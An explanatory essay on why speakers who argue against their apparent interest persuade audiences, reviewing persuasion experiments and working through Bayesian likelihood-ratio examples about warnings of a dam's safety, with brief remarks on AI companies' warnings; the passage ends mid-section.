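# Audience expectations and the persuasive effect of unexpected positions

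## The unexpected-position effect and the two beliefs it needs

A speaker who argues against their own apparent interest often persuades an audience better than one who argues for it. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams published one of the earliest experiments on this effect in 1966, in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*. Their speaker was either a criminal or a prosecutor, who argued that the courts should have either more power or less.

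A speaker with low prestige would normally be less persuasive, because audiences give more weight to credible speakers. A social psychology textbook from Macmillan defines credibility as being both expert and trustworthy. In a 1951 study, Hovland and Weiss gave people an article in favour of selling antihistamines without a prescription. Readers agreed more often if they thought it came from a medical journal than from a popular magazine. A criminal talking about the courts starts with little credibility, because he has little standing and anyone can see why he might want judges to have less power over him.

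Each of the two speakers argues for each of the two positions, which gives four combinations. When the criminal argues for weaker courts, he says what most listeners would expect any criminal to say. When he argues for stronger courts, he supports strengthening what he has most reason to fear. His reputation and inside knowledge of the courts are the same in both cases, so they cannot explain a difference in how well he persuades. The difference could still arise because the argument for stronger courts is better or more popular. The prosecutor helps to rule that out, because a better argument should also make him more persuasive, even though everyone expects him to make it.

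In one experiment, a criminal who called for stronger law enforcement was very persuasive, according to the brief account in Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*. *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation* (Petty, Fleming and colleagues, 2001) counts the experiment among those in which a speaker who broke the audience's expectations seemed more trustworthy than one who met them, and the message seemed more valid. The usual explanation is that listeners who cannot attribute a statement to self-interest attribute it to the facts instead.

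### What the experiment left unmeasured

That explanation depends on what the audience expected before the speaker began, which the early experimenters seldom checked. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) lists nine studies that fit the pattern, including the one with the criminal and the prosecutor. In these studies, speakers who took positions at odds with their character or situation generally seemed more honest, sincere, expert and impartial, and they changed more minds. But few of the researchers had asked participants what position they expected to hear, and few had asked why they thought the speaker took the position he did.

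Some experiments in the same tradition did not produce the predicted effect, and Wood suspected that the researchers may have failed to set up the expectation. Unless researchers measure what the audience believed, they cannot tell whether this happened or the theory is wrong. Positive results are ambiguous for the same reason. Readers who responded favourably to a criminal arguing for strong courts may have reasoned that he was speaking against his interest, or they may have thought he had reformed and liked him for it.

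Petty and colleagues raise a different problem. When the criminal asks for stronger courts, he says something unexpected and also visibly acts against his own interest. The 1966 design cannot separate the effects of the two, because the unexpected position was always the one against the speaker's interest. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of unexpected position helps a speaker, but not whether the surprise or the sacrifice is responsible.

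### Position expectation

The *unexpected-position effect* is the gain in credibility or persuasion that a speaker gets from taking a position the audience did not expect from them. The audience's *position expectation* is what it thinks the speaker will say. This expectation is *confirmed* if the speaker takes that position and *disconfirmed* if not.

A position expectation concerns which side the speaker will take. Audiences also have other expectations, such as how good the speaker's arguments will be. Petty and colleagues give an example of each. An audience may expect a Republican legislator to speak for tax cuts, which is an expectation about position. It may also expect a car salesman to have many good things to say about a car, which is an expectation about argument quality. A salesman who makes unexpectedly bad arguments for his car is still taking the expected side.

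Measuring a position expectation is simple if it is done before the message arrives. In her experiment, Wood set aside 79 students for this purpose. They read an interview in which a student called Jim H. gave his views on freedom of speech, but not the later interview in which he took a position on restricting pornography on campus. They then rated how likely he was to take a given position on that question, using a 15-point scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". A separate group was used because people who have already heard the message can no longer reliably report what they would have predicted, and asking the main participants for a prediction beforehand would alert them that predictions mattered.

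According to Petty and colleagues, audiences base these expectations on a speaker's past behaviour, the groups the speaker belongs to, and general beliefs about how people act. Wood adds the situation, such as the known opinions of the people the speaker is addressing. Listeners differ in what they know about these things, so their expectations differ too, and the same speech can surprise some of them and not others. A colleague who has heard the legislator complain about the deficit for years will not be surprised when he votes against a tax cut, but the legislator's constituents might be.

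Most experiments compare speakers who disconfirm the audience's expectations with speakers who confirm them, so a gap between the two could mean that the unexpected speaker gained something or that the expected speaker lost something. In 1968, Koeske and Crano tried to separate these explanations by adding a speaker about whom the audience had no expectations. Wood reports that the speaker who said the expected thing was slightly less credible than this neutral speaker but equally persuasive. This is a single, old experiment, but it suggests that being predictable does a speaker little harm, and that most of any gap in persuasion is probably a gain for the unexpected speaker.

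### The two beliefs

Interest enters because it is the commonest ground for predicting what someone will say. *Perceived interest* is what the audience believes the speaker stands to gain or lose, whether or not the belief is true. Most people, as the textbook from Macmillan observes, know that those who try to change their minds usually have something to gain by it, and they wonder whether they are hearing the whole truth. The book's example is the actor Dennis Haysbert, who recommends the insurer Allstate in its commercials. Viewers can see that Allstate pays him, so his perceived interest could hardly be plainer. (He is an effective spokesman anyway, which the textbook credits to his looks and his likeable manner. Credibility is one route to persuasion among several.)

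A speaker can escape this suspicion without arguing against interest. In 1962, Walster and Festinger played participants a recording presented as a live conversation between two graduate students in the next room. Participants who believed the pair did not know anyone was listening moved further towards the pair's opinions than participants who believed the pair knew. Apparently, listeners do not suspect a speaker of slanting a remark for an audience the speaker does not know about. Public speakers rarely have that option and have to look disinterested to an audience that knows persuasion is going on, which they can do by arguing against their own interest.

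The unexpected-position effect works only if the audience holds certain beliefs. Petty and colleagues write in the general discussion of their article that at least two seem necessary before a speaker can violate an expectation based on interest. The audience must believe that the speaker, or the speaker's group, has an interest at stake, and it must expect people to act in line with that interest.

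Suppose a homeowner asks a roofer whether her twenty-year-old roof needs replacing. He inspects it and tells her it will last another ten years. If she believes that he makes his money from new roofs, and that roofers generally recommend them, his answer will impress her, because the most likely reason for him to give up the work is that the roof is sound.

Suppose she instead thinks he is a municipal inspector on a fixed salary, who installs nothing. She no longer believes he has something to lose, so his answer is an ordinary professional opinion. She may well accept it because of his expertise, but saying "keep the roof" rather than "replace it" doesn't make him more persuasive.

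Now suppose she has that belief but lacks the other. She knows he makes his living selling roofs, but all her neighbours have told her that he is always sending people away and telling them to wait, so she expected him to say the roof would last. She may trust him a good deal, perhaps more than any other roofer in town, but she already trusted him before they spoke, and his answer adds little to that trust. It may even be weaker evidence about the roof than the same answer from a pushier roofer, because he gives it so often.

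Petty and colleagues themselves mention more general cases. Some collections of people are too loose for anyone to see them as sharing an interest, so no member can go against it. In some cultures, people may expect others to set self-interest aside. A speaker who does so there should not seem more trustworthy, because audiences infer character mainly from behaviour they did not expect. And when a group plainly does not deserve some benefit, listeners may expect even its own members to say so.

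Petty and colleagues infer these two conditions from their experiments and leave testing them to future work. The phrase "at least" also allows for further requirements. But the logic is hard to fault for any expectation that rests on interest. An audience must perceive an interest for a position to seem to go against it, and must assume that people follow their interests to be surprised when a speaker doesn't. The criminal and the prosecutor demonstrate the effect so clearly because nearly everyone already holds both beliefs about them, which may be one reason early researchers did not think to measure expectations. When speakers' interests are less familiar, researchers have to check whether the audience holds these beliefs.

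The conditions do not cover every unexpected position. Wood's Jim H. was a student with opinions about free speech who stood to gain nothing obvious from either answer on pornography, yet readers could predict his answer from his values. An audience may therefore firmly expect a speaker to take a position even when he has no self-interest in it, and he may take a different one without visibly sacrificing anything. Petty and colleagues say that the surprising speaker in earlier experiments of this kind had always violated self-interest. That is a fair description of the criminal who argued for stronger courts, but it seems too sweeping given a design like Wood's.

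### Real interest, perceived interest and surprise

People who discuss speaking against one's interest often confuse three things: what the speaker actually stands to gain or lose, what the audience believes about that, and how surprised the audience is.

The roofer's real interest may differ from the one the homeowner sees. Perhaps he has more work than he can handle until spring and would rather not take on a fiddly old roof. Telling her to wait is then no sacrifice, and may even suit him, but she doesn't know this and credits him with making one. She can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose he is giving up a sale he badly needs, but she believes her insurance company sent him to avoid paying a claim. She will hear "the roof is fine" as exactly what such a man would say, and give him no credit for his honesty. In both cases she judges him by the interest she thinks he has, and his real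 interest affects her judgement only if she finds out about it.

This makes the effect open to abuse. A speaker who convinces an audience that taking a position involves a sacrifice gains credibility even if it doesn't. It also means that honest speakers sometimes gain no credibility from a real sacrifice, because the audience doesn't know what they give up by saying or doing something.

Surprise is a reaction to a mismatch between what people predicted and what they heard. People can be surprised by a statement without knowing why the speaker made it. A roofer who told a homeowner to tear off her tiles and plant a meadow on the roof would surprise her, but she would probably not trust him more. Petty and colleagues had readers rate their surprise and the speaker's trustworthiness on separate scales, and found that a speaker who went against the interest of his own group surprised readers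 without gaining any trust. Anyone who wants to know whether the effect has occurred therefore has to measure trust or persuasion directly, because surprise does not prove that the speaker has become more credible.

People may not hold either belief when the speaker is an AI company. Some of these companies have warned for years that AI could cause catastrophe, so people may now expect such warnings. A company may also halt, meaning that it stops or postpones training, deploying or releasing a model. People can count a halt as a sacrifice only if they believe the company loses something by it, and they may not know what it loses.

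## How a broken expectation becomes trust

An unexpected position makes a speaker more credible only if listeners attribute it to a reason that reflects well on him. In Wood's account, listeners use what they know about the speaker and his situation to predict, before the message, which side he will take. After hearing him, they ask why he took the side he did. They judge from their answer whether he is biased, and they change their own opinion more if they think he isn't.

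Listeners use what they know about a speaker's motives both to predict what the speaker will say and to explain it afterwards. Suppose a woman viewing a flat knows that the letting agent will earn a commission if she signs. She expects him to praise the flat, and when he does, the commission explains why. If he tells her instead that the bedroom floods every winter, the commission can't explain the remark, so she has to look for another explanation, most obviously that the bedroom does flood.

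In Wood's model, the cause a listener settles on affects her opinion only by changing how biased she thinks the speaker is. The woman decides that the agent spoke because of the facts, so she regards him as unbiased on this point and believes him. The content of the message also matters, so Wood added another route to opinion change, based on how many of the speaker's arguments the listener remembers.

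### Discounting and augmentation

The psychologist Harold Kelley proposed two principles for how people choose among possible causes of someone's behavior. Applied to persuasion, *discounting* means that listeners are less inclined to attribute a statement to the facts when another cause, such as self-interest, would explain it. *Augmentation* means that they are more inclined to attribute it to the facts when the speaker had a reason not to make it.

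When the agent praises the flat, the woman discounts what he says because he would probably have praised it anyway, though the flat may be excellent and he may sincerely think so. Petty and colleagues describe expected positions in the same way, saying that the audience can't tell whether the speaker takes such a position because it is true or because he gains by it. Unless the woman looks into the agent's arguments herself, her opinion of the flat therefore stays roughly the same.

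The agent's commission no longer explains his remark when he mentions the flooding. It gave him a reason to keep quiet, so whatever made him speak must have been strong enough to overcome it. A friend who used to live in the building could also have warned her about the bedroom. The friend earns no commission, so she has no reason to discount his warning, but he also had no reason to keep quiet. If people augment, the agent's warning should convince her more than the same warning from an equally well-informed friend. If they only discount, the two warnings should be equally convincing, and both should count for more than the agent's praise.

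Augmentation helps the agent only if the facts are the most plausible remaining cause of his remark. He may have other reasons for it, such as wanting to keep the flat for his nephew or having quarrelled with the landlord. If the woman thinks of the nephew, she has a new selfish explanation and will discount the remark as she would have discounted praise. Wood points out that when she and her colleagues first stated the theory, they assumed listeners would see only one plausible reason for an unexpected position, that the facts compelled it. She designed her thesis experiment partly to find out when that assumption fails.

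### Biased knowledge and biased reporting

Wood and her colleagues distinguish two suspicions an audience may have about a speaker. One is *knowledge bias*, the belief that the speaker's background distorts what they know. The other is *reporting bias*, the belief that pressure keeps the speaker from saying what they really think.

Listeners can rely on what a speaker says only if his beliefs match the facts and his words match his beliefs. Those who suspect a knowledge bias doubt that his beliefs match the facts, but they can still think him sincere. For example, a man from a fishing family who insists that the catch quotas are too strict probably means it, and his neighbours may like him for that but still not trust his estimate of the cod stocks. Listeners who suspect a reporting bias doubt that a speaker's words match his beliefs, so they regard him as insincere, even if they think he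 knows the truth.

In Wood's account, knowledge bias and reporting bias can each come from either the person or the situation. A speaker may have distorted knowledge because of his past affiliations, or because he has seen only part of the information. He may hold back his real opinion because he is extremely polite and would hold it back from anyone, or because his audience would dislike it.

Self-interest can make an audience suspect either reporting bias or knowledge bias. An online textbook from Lumen Learning gives the example of an expert witness paid by the lawyers in a case, whose testimony listeners may discount. One juror may suspect that he shades his testimony to please the lawyers, which is a reporting bias. Another may suspect that, after twenty years of working for defendants, he has come to see every accident as they do, which is a knowledge bias. Proof that he says the same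 things to his wife at home would reassure the first juror but not the second, who already believes he is sincere but thinks he is wrong.

### The candidate for mayor

Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken tested both kinds of bias in 1978, in *Causal Inferences about Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change*. Students read about a pollution dispute in a small town in the American West. The town's main company could overhaul its waste disposal and risk financial trouble, or make gradual changes and risk permanently polluting a local river. The description left students neutral about the right solution. A lawyer running for mayor then gave a campaign speech in favour of the environment.

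The candidate always took the same side, so the researchers could vary students' expectations only by changing what they told students about him and his audience. To suggest a knowledge bias, they gave him past ties to either industrial or environmental interests. To suggest a reporting bias, they described him speaking either to company workers or to a crowd of environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism. The speech matched students' expectations when he had environmentalist ties or spoke to environmentalists, and broke them when he had industry ties or spoke to the company's workers. Using the same speech is a strength of the design, because the candidate could not do better in one version by having better arguments.

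According to Wood's account, students who heard a speech that fitted the candidate's past thought his past had done much to shape his position. They judged him sincere but doubted that he was right, because they thought his view of the issue was distorted. Students who heard a speech that suited the crowd thought the crowd's opinion had influenced him. They judged him insincere and also doubted his position. In both cases he persuaded students less than when his position broke their expectations.

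The two suspicions reduced support for the candidate's position in much the same way, but they affected views of his character differently. That difference presumably matters later. If voters think he is sincere but has a one-sided view of rivers, they can still believe him about the school budget, where his background is irrelevant. They have less reason to believe him if they think he tells each crowd what it wants to hear.

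If people augment, students should have rated "facts" as more important in leading the candidate to his position when the speech was unexpected, but they did not. Wood thinks the wording was at fault, because she found the predicted difference in her thesis after changing "facts" to "factual evidence". She may be right, but a difference that appears only after such a small change of wording is not very reliable. Without that difference, the 1978 experiment supports discounting better than augmentation.

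### Measuring each step

In her own experiment, Wood gave 288 women studying psychology the interviews with Jim H., the student with strong views on free speech. In one version he favoured unlimited free speech, belonged to a Unitarian church, supported abortion, and had written a paper on free speech for a journalism course. In another he opposed unlimited free speech, was Catholic, opposed abortion, and had written his paper for a religious studies course. A control group learned nothing about his background. In the later interview he always disagreed with the reader about restricting pornography on campus. When he opposed restrictions, he argued that pornography has a cathartic effect and that sex crimes in Scandinavia had fallen since it became legal there. When he supported them, he argued that viewers imitate what they see and that sex crimes in Scandinavia had risen.

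Wood complained that few earlier researchers had measured what their audiences expected, and she used a separate group of 79 students to do so. On a 15-point scale, they rated the likelihood that Jim would take the position matching his background at 12.04 on average, and the likelihood that he would take the opposite one at 4.1. Readers therefore had a firm expectation that Jim could confirm or break. The students also thought about equally well of Jim whichever background he had, except that they found the defender of free speech slightly more open-minded. He therefore probably did not do better in some versions merely because readers liked him more from the start.

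When Jim took the unexpected side, readers thought factual evidence had influenced him more and his background less. They also found him less biased and more objective. They found him equally sincere in every version, as we would expect if they suspected only a knowledge bias.

Yet they discounted the unexpected statement somewhat. When asked for Jim's true, private opinion, they placed it nearer the middle of the scale if his statement clashed with his background than if the two agreed. They seem to have combined what he said with what they would have predicted of him. Jim also told the interviewer that he had recently read an article on the effects of pornography, which helped him look as if he had followed the evidence. A speaker who abandons his expected position without mentioning any evidence might get less credit for it.

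Wood then used path analysis, a set of regressions, to estimate how strongly each step in the chain predicts the next. Each coefficient in the table below is the change in the later measure, in standard deviations, that goes with a one-standard-deviation increase in the earlier one. All are from the readers whose expectations Jim broke.

| Earlier step | Later step | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Reader credits factual evidence | Reader sees Jim as unbiased | 0.24 |
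| Reader credits Jim's background | Reader sees Jim as unbiased | −0.17 |
| Reader sees Jim as unbiased | Reader changes opinion | 0.40 |
| Reader sees Jim as unbiased | Reader recalls his arguments | −0.21 |
| Reader recalls his arguments | Reader changes opinion | 0.32 |

Readers who were one standard deviation above average in attributing Jim's position to the evidence saw him as 0.24 standard deviations less biased. That difference in perceived bias went with about 0.1 standard deviations more opinion change (0.24 × 0.40). As Wood's model requires, readers' explanations for Jim's position did not predict opinion change directly once she controlled for perceived bias and recall. But these explanations accounted for only 10% of the variation in perceived bias among these readers. Perceived bias and recall together explained 21% of the variation in opinion change.

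The recall coefficients show that trust also reduced Jim's persuasiveness slightly. Readers who thought him unbiased remembered fewer of his arguments, and readers who remembered fewer arguments changed their opinions less. This takes about 0.07 (0.21 × 0.32) off the 0.40 that he gained from seeming unbiased, so he kept most of the gain. The reduction may not occur with every subject. In 1975 Eagly and Chaiken found that readers remembered more of an unexpected speaker's arguments, and Wood suggests that this was because their topics, venereal disease and the job market for graduates, mattered more to students.

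Path analysis cannot show that the steps happen in this order. Wood assumed the order and measured how well the ratings fitted it, and she collected all the ratings after people had finished reading. Someone convinced by Jim's arguments may have decided afterwards that he was fair-minded, which would produce the same correlation between perceived bias and opinion change. The comparisons between versions are better evidence because Wood controlled whether Jim's position was expected. They show that an unexpected position changes what people think caused the statement and how biased they think the speaker is.

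### The effect on opinion

Wood contradicts herself about whether the unexpected position also changed more minds. She writes in her results section that readers changed their opinions more when Jim confirmed their expectations, but in her discussion that he was more persuasive when he disconfirmed them.

The sentence in the results section is probably a slip. In a footnote, Wood reports a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference in only one direction, and justifies it by predicting that broken expectations make a message more persuasive. The test would have helped her only if the difference ran that way. She also presents her findings as a replication of the 1978 experiment. In 1981 she published another article with Eagly, who had chaired her thesis committee. Lumen Learning cites that article and the 1978 experiment for the claim that listeners may discount people who argue in their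 own interest. It would be strange to cite the article for this claim if it reported the opposite result, although a textbook citation is weak evidence of what an experiment found.

Even if the difference ran in the predicted direction, it was small, and Wood calls it marginally significant. Chance alone would produce a test statistic at least as large as hers (F = 2.57) about 8% of the time, and researchers usually want less than 5%. The one-tailed test brings the figure under 5%, but it is lenient for a comparison of three groups, which can differ in more than one direction.

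Wood reports that Jim's unexpected position had a large effect on what readers thought had caused it, a smaller effect on how biased they thought he was, and the smallest on their opinions. A chain of loosely connected steps should produce that pattern, since some of the effect is lost at each step. The pattern also fits Petty and colleagues' summary of earlier experiments, in which the consistent finding is a gain in credibility. A speaker who breaks an expectation will probably seem less biased, but may not change many people's opinions.

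### Extreme claims

Wood predicted that an unexpected position would lose its advantage if the claim was extreme. A listener who finds a claim outlandish is unlikely to believe that the facts led the speaker to it, so she won't give the facts more weight as an explanation for the speaker's position. Wood based the prediction on social judgment theory, which Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland had set out in 1961. According to this theory, people compare a message with their own opinion and reject it if the two are too far apart.

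In half of the versions, Jim took a moderate position. He said there were good reasons on both sides and guessed that pornography possibly should, or possibly shouldn't, be allowed on campus. In the other half, he said that it definitely should or definitely shouldn't. On a 15-point scale with its midpoint at 8, readers placed his extreme statements at 13.93 and 1.81 and his moderate ones at 11.02 and 4.93.

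Contrary to the prediction, readers changed their opinions about as much in response to extreme statements as to moderate ones, and they explained both kinds in the same way. But they found Jim less objective when his statements were extreme, whether or not they had expected his position.

Wood offers several explanations. People may not need to find a speaker's position reasonable before they credit him with following the facts. Or her readers may have been more even-handed than usual because they knew they were in an experiment. Or they may have cared too little about the issue to reject any position. They rated its importance at 8.86 on a 15-point scale, and social judgment theory implies that people who care little about an issue find fewer positions unacceptable.

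The student's extreme position, that pornography definitely should not be allowed on campus, was also not very strange. Readers who disagreed with him had surely met this opinion before and could easily imagine that evidence had led someone to it. Wood did not test claims that most people find incredible, so her reasoning may still hold for those.

### Bonus or penalty

Augmentation would produce a bonus for the unexpected speaker, and discounting would produce a penalty for the expected one. Wood predicted both, and her control group, which had no expectation about Jim, lets us tell the two effects apart.

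Her results are mixed. Readers gave factual evidence more weight when Jim surprised them than when they knew nothing about him, and no less weight when he said what they expected. Their ratings of how unbiased he was followed the same pattern, although surprise raised them only marginally. Readers rated Jim as less objective than the unknown Jim when he said what they expected, but no more objective when he surprised them. Neither version of Jim changed significantly more or fewer minds than the unknown one.

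*The effect of congruous and incongruous source-statement combinations upon the judged credibility* (Koeske and Crano, 1968) found that a predictable speaker lost a little credibility but no persuasive power, which makes a large penalty for predictability unlikely. The result is weaker evidence of a bonus for unexpected positions than it may seem, because Wood also lists the experiment among those that did not always produce the predicted effects. If the unexpected speaker gained no persuasive power, there was no difference in persuasion to explain.

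The neutral speaker is an imperfect baseline because people start guessing about a speaker as soon as he speaks. Wood's control readers knew only Jim's stated position, yet they still formed a view of what he privately thought. Some may have assumed that a young man who wanted pornography banned was a religious conservative, and discounted him a little for it. If so, a penalty measured against him would look smaller than it is.

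On balance, these experiments suggest that people explain a statement more favourably when it is unexpected, but they leave open whether people also find it more persuasive.

The two answers have different consequences for a speaker about whom people have no expectations. If the advantage is a bonus, listeners believe an unknown speaker about as much as a predictable one, and less than someone who argues against a known leaning. A charity campaigning against gambling would then do better with a former casino manager than with an equally expert but unknown economist. If the difference is a penalty, the unknown economist is as credible as the casino manager, because listeners have no reason to suspect either. The charity would then only need to avoid a spokesman whom people expect to condemn gambling, such as a preacher.

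The consequences also differ for a speaker who stops surprising people. Suppose the casino manager tours the country for ten years, until every audience knows him as a campaigner against gambling. If surprising speakers get a bonus, he loses his and becomes about as credible as a stranger with the same expertise. If audiences penalize predictable speakers, he may end up less credible than the stranger, because audiences can now explain what he says by his role as a campaigner, whether or not it is true.

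## How much a warning should move a listener who half expected it

Discounting and augmentation indicate which way a listener should adjust, but not how far. To work out the amount using probability theory, the listener must estimate how likely the speaker would be to give a warning if the danger were real, and how likely if it were not.

Suppose a woman lives below an old dam and thinks there is a 20% chance that it is unsafe. The dam's manager then says on local radio that it is unsafe. He would lose his job if the dam closed, so she thinks he would be reluctant to say this. She thinks there is a 60% chance he would say it if the dam is unsafe and a 5% chance if it is safe. All figures about the dam, here and below, are made up.

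Among 1,000 villages in the same position, 200 would have an unsafe dam, and the manager would warn 120 of them. The other 800 would have a safe dam, and he would warn 40 of them. Of the 160 villages that hear a warning, 120 (75%) have an unsafe dam, so the woman should raise her estimate from 20% to 75%.

The general rule comes from the same steps. Call the danger D and the warning W. Let *a* be the chance of a warning if the danger is real, and *b* the chance of a warning if it is not. Before the manager speaks, the chance that the danger is real and he warns of it is P(D) × *a*. The chance that there is no danger and he warns anyway is P(not D) × *b*. Once she has heard the warning, only these two possibilities remain, and dividing one by the other gives her new odds:

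P(D | W) / P(not D | W) = [P(D) / P(not D)] × (*a* / *b*)

The vertical bar means "given". Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't, so a 20% chance is odds of 0.25, or 1 to 4. The last factor, *a*/*b*, is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times as probable the warning is if the danger is real as if it is not. The posterior odds (after the warning) equal the prior odds (before it) times the likelihood ratio. The manager's ratio is 0.6/0.05, or 12, which turns odds of 1 to 4 into odds of 3 to 1, or 75%.

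The manager's interest in keeping quiet makes his warning more convincing only because it lowers *b* by a larger factor than *a*. If fear for his job made him a tenth as likely to speak in either case, *a* would be 0.06 and *b* 0.005. The ratio would still be 12, so his warning would be no more convincing.

Now suppose the warning comes from a campaigner who has wanted the dam removed for twenty years. The woman thinks he would call it unsafe with a chance of 0.9 if it were and 0.7 if it weren't. He is more likely than the manager to speak up about a real danger, but the likelihood ratio of his warning is only about 1.3, so it raises her probability that the dam is unsafe from 20% to 24%. She discounts the warning because he has another reason to give it, which makes *b* high.

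### When the listener isn't sure who is speaking

Listeners often don't know which description fits a speaker. Suppose an engineer calls the dam unsafe, and the woman can't tell whether he speaks for the manager or for the campaigner. She gives each an even chance and assumes he would behave as his employer does. Averaging the values for the two gives an *a* of 0.75 and a *b* of 0.375. The ratio is 2, and her estimate of the chance that the dam is unsafe rises to 33%. Before he spoke, she would have put the chance that he would give a warning at 45%, so she half expected it.

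The warning is also evidence about who the engineer works for, so she shouldn't simply average 75% and 24% to get about 50%. The campaigner's engineer would give a warning 74% of the time and the manager's only 16% of the time. Having heard one, she should lower the chance that he works for the manager from 50% to 18%. Weighting the 75% by 18% and the 24% by 82% gives 33% again.

Two listeners who disagree about a speaker's bias can therefore change their beliefs by very different amounts after hearing the same words. Suen (2025), in *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation*, argues that this is enough to keep people's opinions apart, or drive them further apart, even if everyone reasons by Bayes' rule, the formula above.

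They can even move in opposite directions. Suppose a neighbour suspects that the campaigner warns most when inspections go well, to distract from the good news. She puts *a* at 0.5 and *b* at 0.8. The ratio is below 1, so his warning should lower her estimate from 20% to about 14%. Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce (2013), in *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters*, use a model of rational choice to explain a similar effect in politics, where negative information about a candidate sometimes strengthens a voter's good opinion of him. A voter who suspects the source may have a sound reason for this response, though researchers often attribute it to motivated reasoning.

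### Surprise and information

How much a warning surprises a listener depends on the overall chance that she would hear it, which is P(D) × *a* + P(not D) × *b*. The ratio of *a* to *b*, together with her initial P(D), determines how much the warning should change her belief in D. The table gives both the surprise and the change in belief for the speakers discussed so far and for two new ones.

| Speaker | *a* | *b* | Belief before | Chance of hearing a warning | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
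|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 0.6 | 0.05 | 20% | 16% | 75% | 10% |
| Campaigner | 0.9 | 0.7 | 20% | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Unknown engineer | 0.75 | 0.375 | 20% | 45% | 33% | 9% |
| Erratic neighbour | 0.1 | 0.1 | 20% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Inspector | 0.9 | 0.05 | 90% | 82% | 99% | 49% |

The erratic neighbour announces disasters at random, and one day in ten he warns about the dam, whatever its condition. His warning surprises people more than the manager's does, because they had only a 10% chance of hearing it. But it shouldn't change what anyone believes about the dam, because its likelihood ratio is 1. The Open University describes an expert in the English criminal case *R v T* who gave some footprint evidence a ratio of 1, which meant that it counted neither for nor against the accused.

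The listener in the last row is a retired builder who has seen cracks in the dam and is already 90% sure that it is unsafe. He fully expects a warning from a careful inspector, and when it comes he moves only to 99%, because he was nearly certain already. Yet the inspector's likelihood ratio is 18, higher than the manager's, and the same report would take the woman from 20% to 82%.

Silence would have moved him much further, down to 49%. The two possible changes, weighted by their probabilities, have to average to zero. *Calibrate Your Ad Response*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, applies this to car advertisements. You may think better of a car because its maker showed you an advertisement, but only if you would have thought worse of it without one.

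The campaigner's warnings raise the woman's estimate by only four points, but if he went quiet, it should drop by twelve, from 20% to 8%. When a speaker always warns, his audience learns little from each warning and would learn much more if he stopped.

A speaker's record may show how rare a statement is without showing how informative it is. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) cites a *Journal of the American Medical Association* article on published reports about new cancer drugs. Reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, and those sponsored by drug companies only 5% of the time, so an unfavourable report sponsored by a drug company is a surprise.

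But 5% is the chance of such a report over good and bad drugs together, and many pairs of *a* and *b* would produce it. Suppose half of the drugs are bad. If companies' researchers criticise 9% of the bad ones and 1% of the good ones, the overall rate is 5% and the ratio is 9. If they criticise 5% of each, the overall rate is still 5%, but the ratio is 1, so criticism is no evidence that a drug is bad. To tell these cases apart, a reader would have to know how often the critical reports turned out to be right. The gap between 38% and 5% doesn't prove distortion, since companies may pay for studies of their more promising drugs.

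### When a warning is "used up"

People sometimes say that a speaker has "used up" his warnings, meaning that another one will not move anybody. Audiences can reach this point in two ways, which leave them with very different beliefs.

Suppose the manager gives his warning in March and repeats it in April. After the March warning, the woman is 75% confident that the dam is unsafe. If he would repeat the warning whether or not the dam is unsafe, she learns nothing new in April and stays at 75%.

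Suppose that in April she learns that the manager will receive a large payment if the dam closes. She had misjudged his interest, and he now looks to her much like the campaigner, with an *a* of 0.9 and a *b* of 0.7. She should return to her original 20% and apply the new ratio to the March warning, which gives 24%. The April warning again doesn't change her estimate, but learning about the payment removes nearly all of the increase that the March warning had produced.

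Anyone who measured only the effect of the April warning would find none in either case. Asking the woman how likely the dam is to be unsafe would distinguish the two cases, and so would a warning about something else. For example, she might have thought there was a 20% chance that the bridge was unsafe too before the manager said it was. If she still trusts him and thinks he has as much to lose by this warning as by the one about the dam, she should raise her estimate to 75%. If she now discounts what he says and thinks he has a similar payment to gain from closing the bridge, she should raise it to only 24%.

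A speaker can lose credibility just by giving a warning, before the listener learns whether he was right or whether he was paid. After the unknown engineer's first warning, the woman thought it 82% likely that he worked for the campaigner. If he then calls the bridge unsafe, she should use an *a* of about 0.85 and a *b* of about 0.58, and move from 20% to 27%, compared with the 33% she reached after his warning about the dam.

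An AI company whose warnings no longer move anyone could have either kind of audience. (The same rule covers a halt, with *a* and *b* as the chances that the company would halt if the danger were real and if it were not.)

### Why repetition adds nothing

Let *r* be the chance that the manager, after warning once, repeats his warning if the danger is real, and *s* the chance that he repeats it if the danger is not real. The likelihood ratio for the two warnings together is (*a*/*b*) × (*r*/*s*). If *r* and *s* are equal, this reduces to *a*/*b*, the ratio for one warning, so the second warning should not move the listener any further.

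Goldman proves the equivalent result for a second expert who agrees with the first. His extreme case is a guru with slavish followers. Anyone who has heard the guru learns nothing from the followers, however many there are, because they would repeat his opinion whether it was true or false. Their agreement would add nothing even if they followed him only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as the rate was the same whether he was right or wrong. Likewise, someone who repeats himself out of habit adds no evidence by doing so.

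Agreement counts as further evidence if the second person could have caught the first one's mistake. Goldman's examples are an eyewitness who saw the event independently, and a colleague who hears the first expert's reasons, looks for objections and finds that they fail. A repeated warning from one person can count for the same reason. Suppose engineers survey the dam between March and April, and the manager then has a 0.9 chance of repeating his warning if the dam is unsafe but only a 0.3 chance if it is safe. The repetition has a likelihood ratio of 3, so it should raise the woman's confidence that the dam is unsafe from 75% to 90%.

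How much evidence a speaker's repeated warnings provide depends less on their number than on whether anything happened between them that might have made him stop.

### Why a listener may want a biased adviser

In *The value of biased information*, Calvert (1985) challenged the intuition that a good adviser should be neutral. Calvert found that, under certain reasonable circumstances, a rational decision-maker using imperfect advice should prefer sources that lean the way she already leans, even if they are no cheaper and she gets no other benefit from the bias.

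Suppose a mayor must decide whether to drain a reservoir, and will do so only if she thinks its dam is more likely unsafe than safe. She initially puts the chance that it is unsafe at 20%, so without advice she leaves the reservoir full and is right 80% of the time. She can consult one person.

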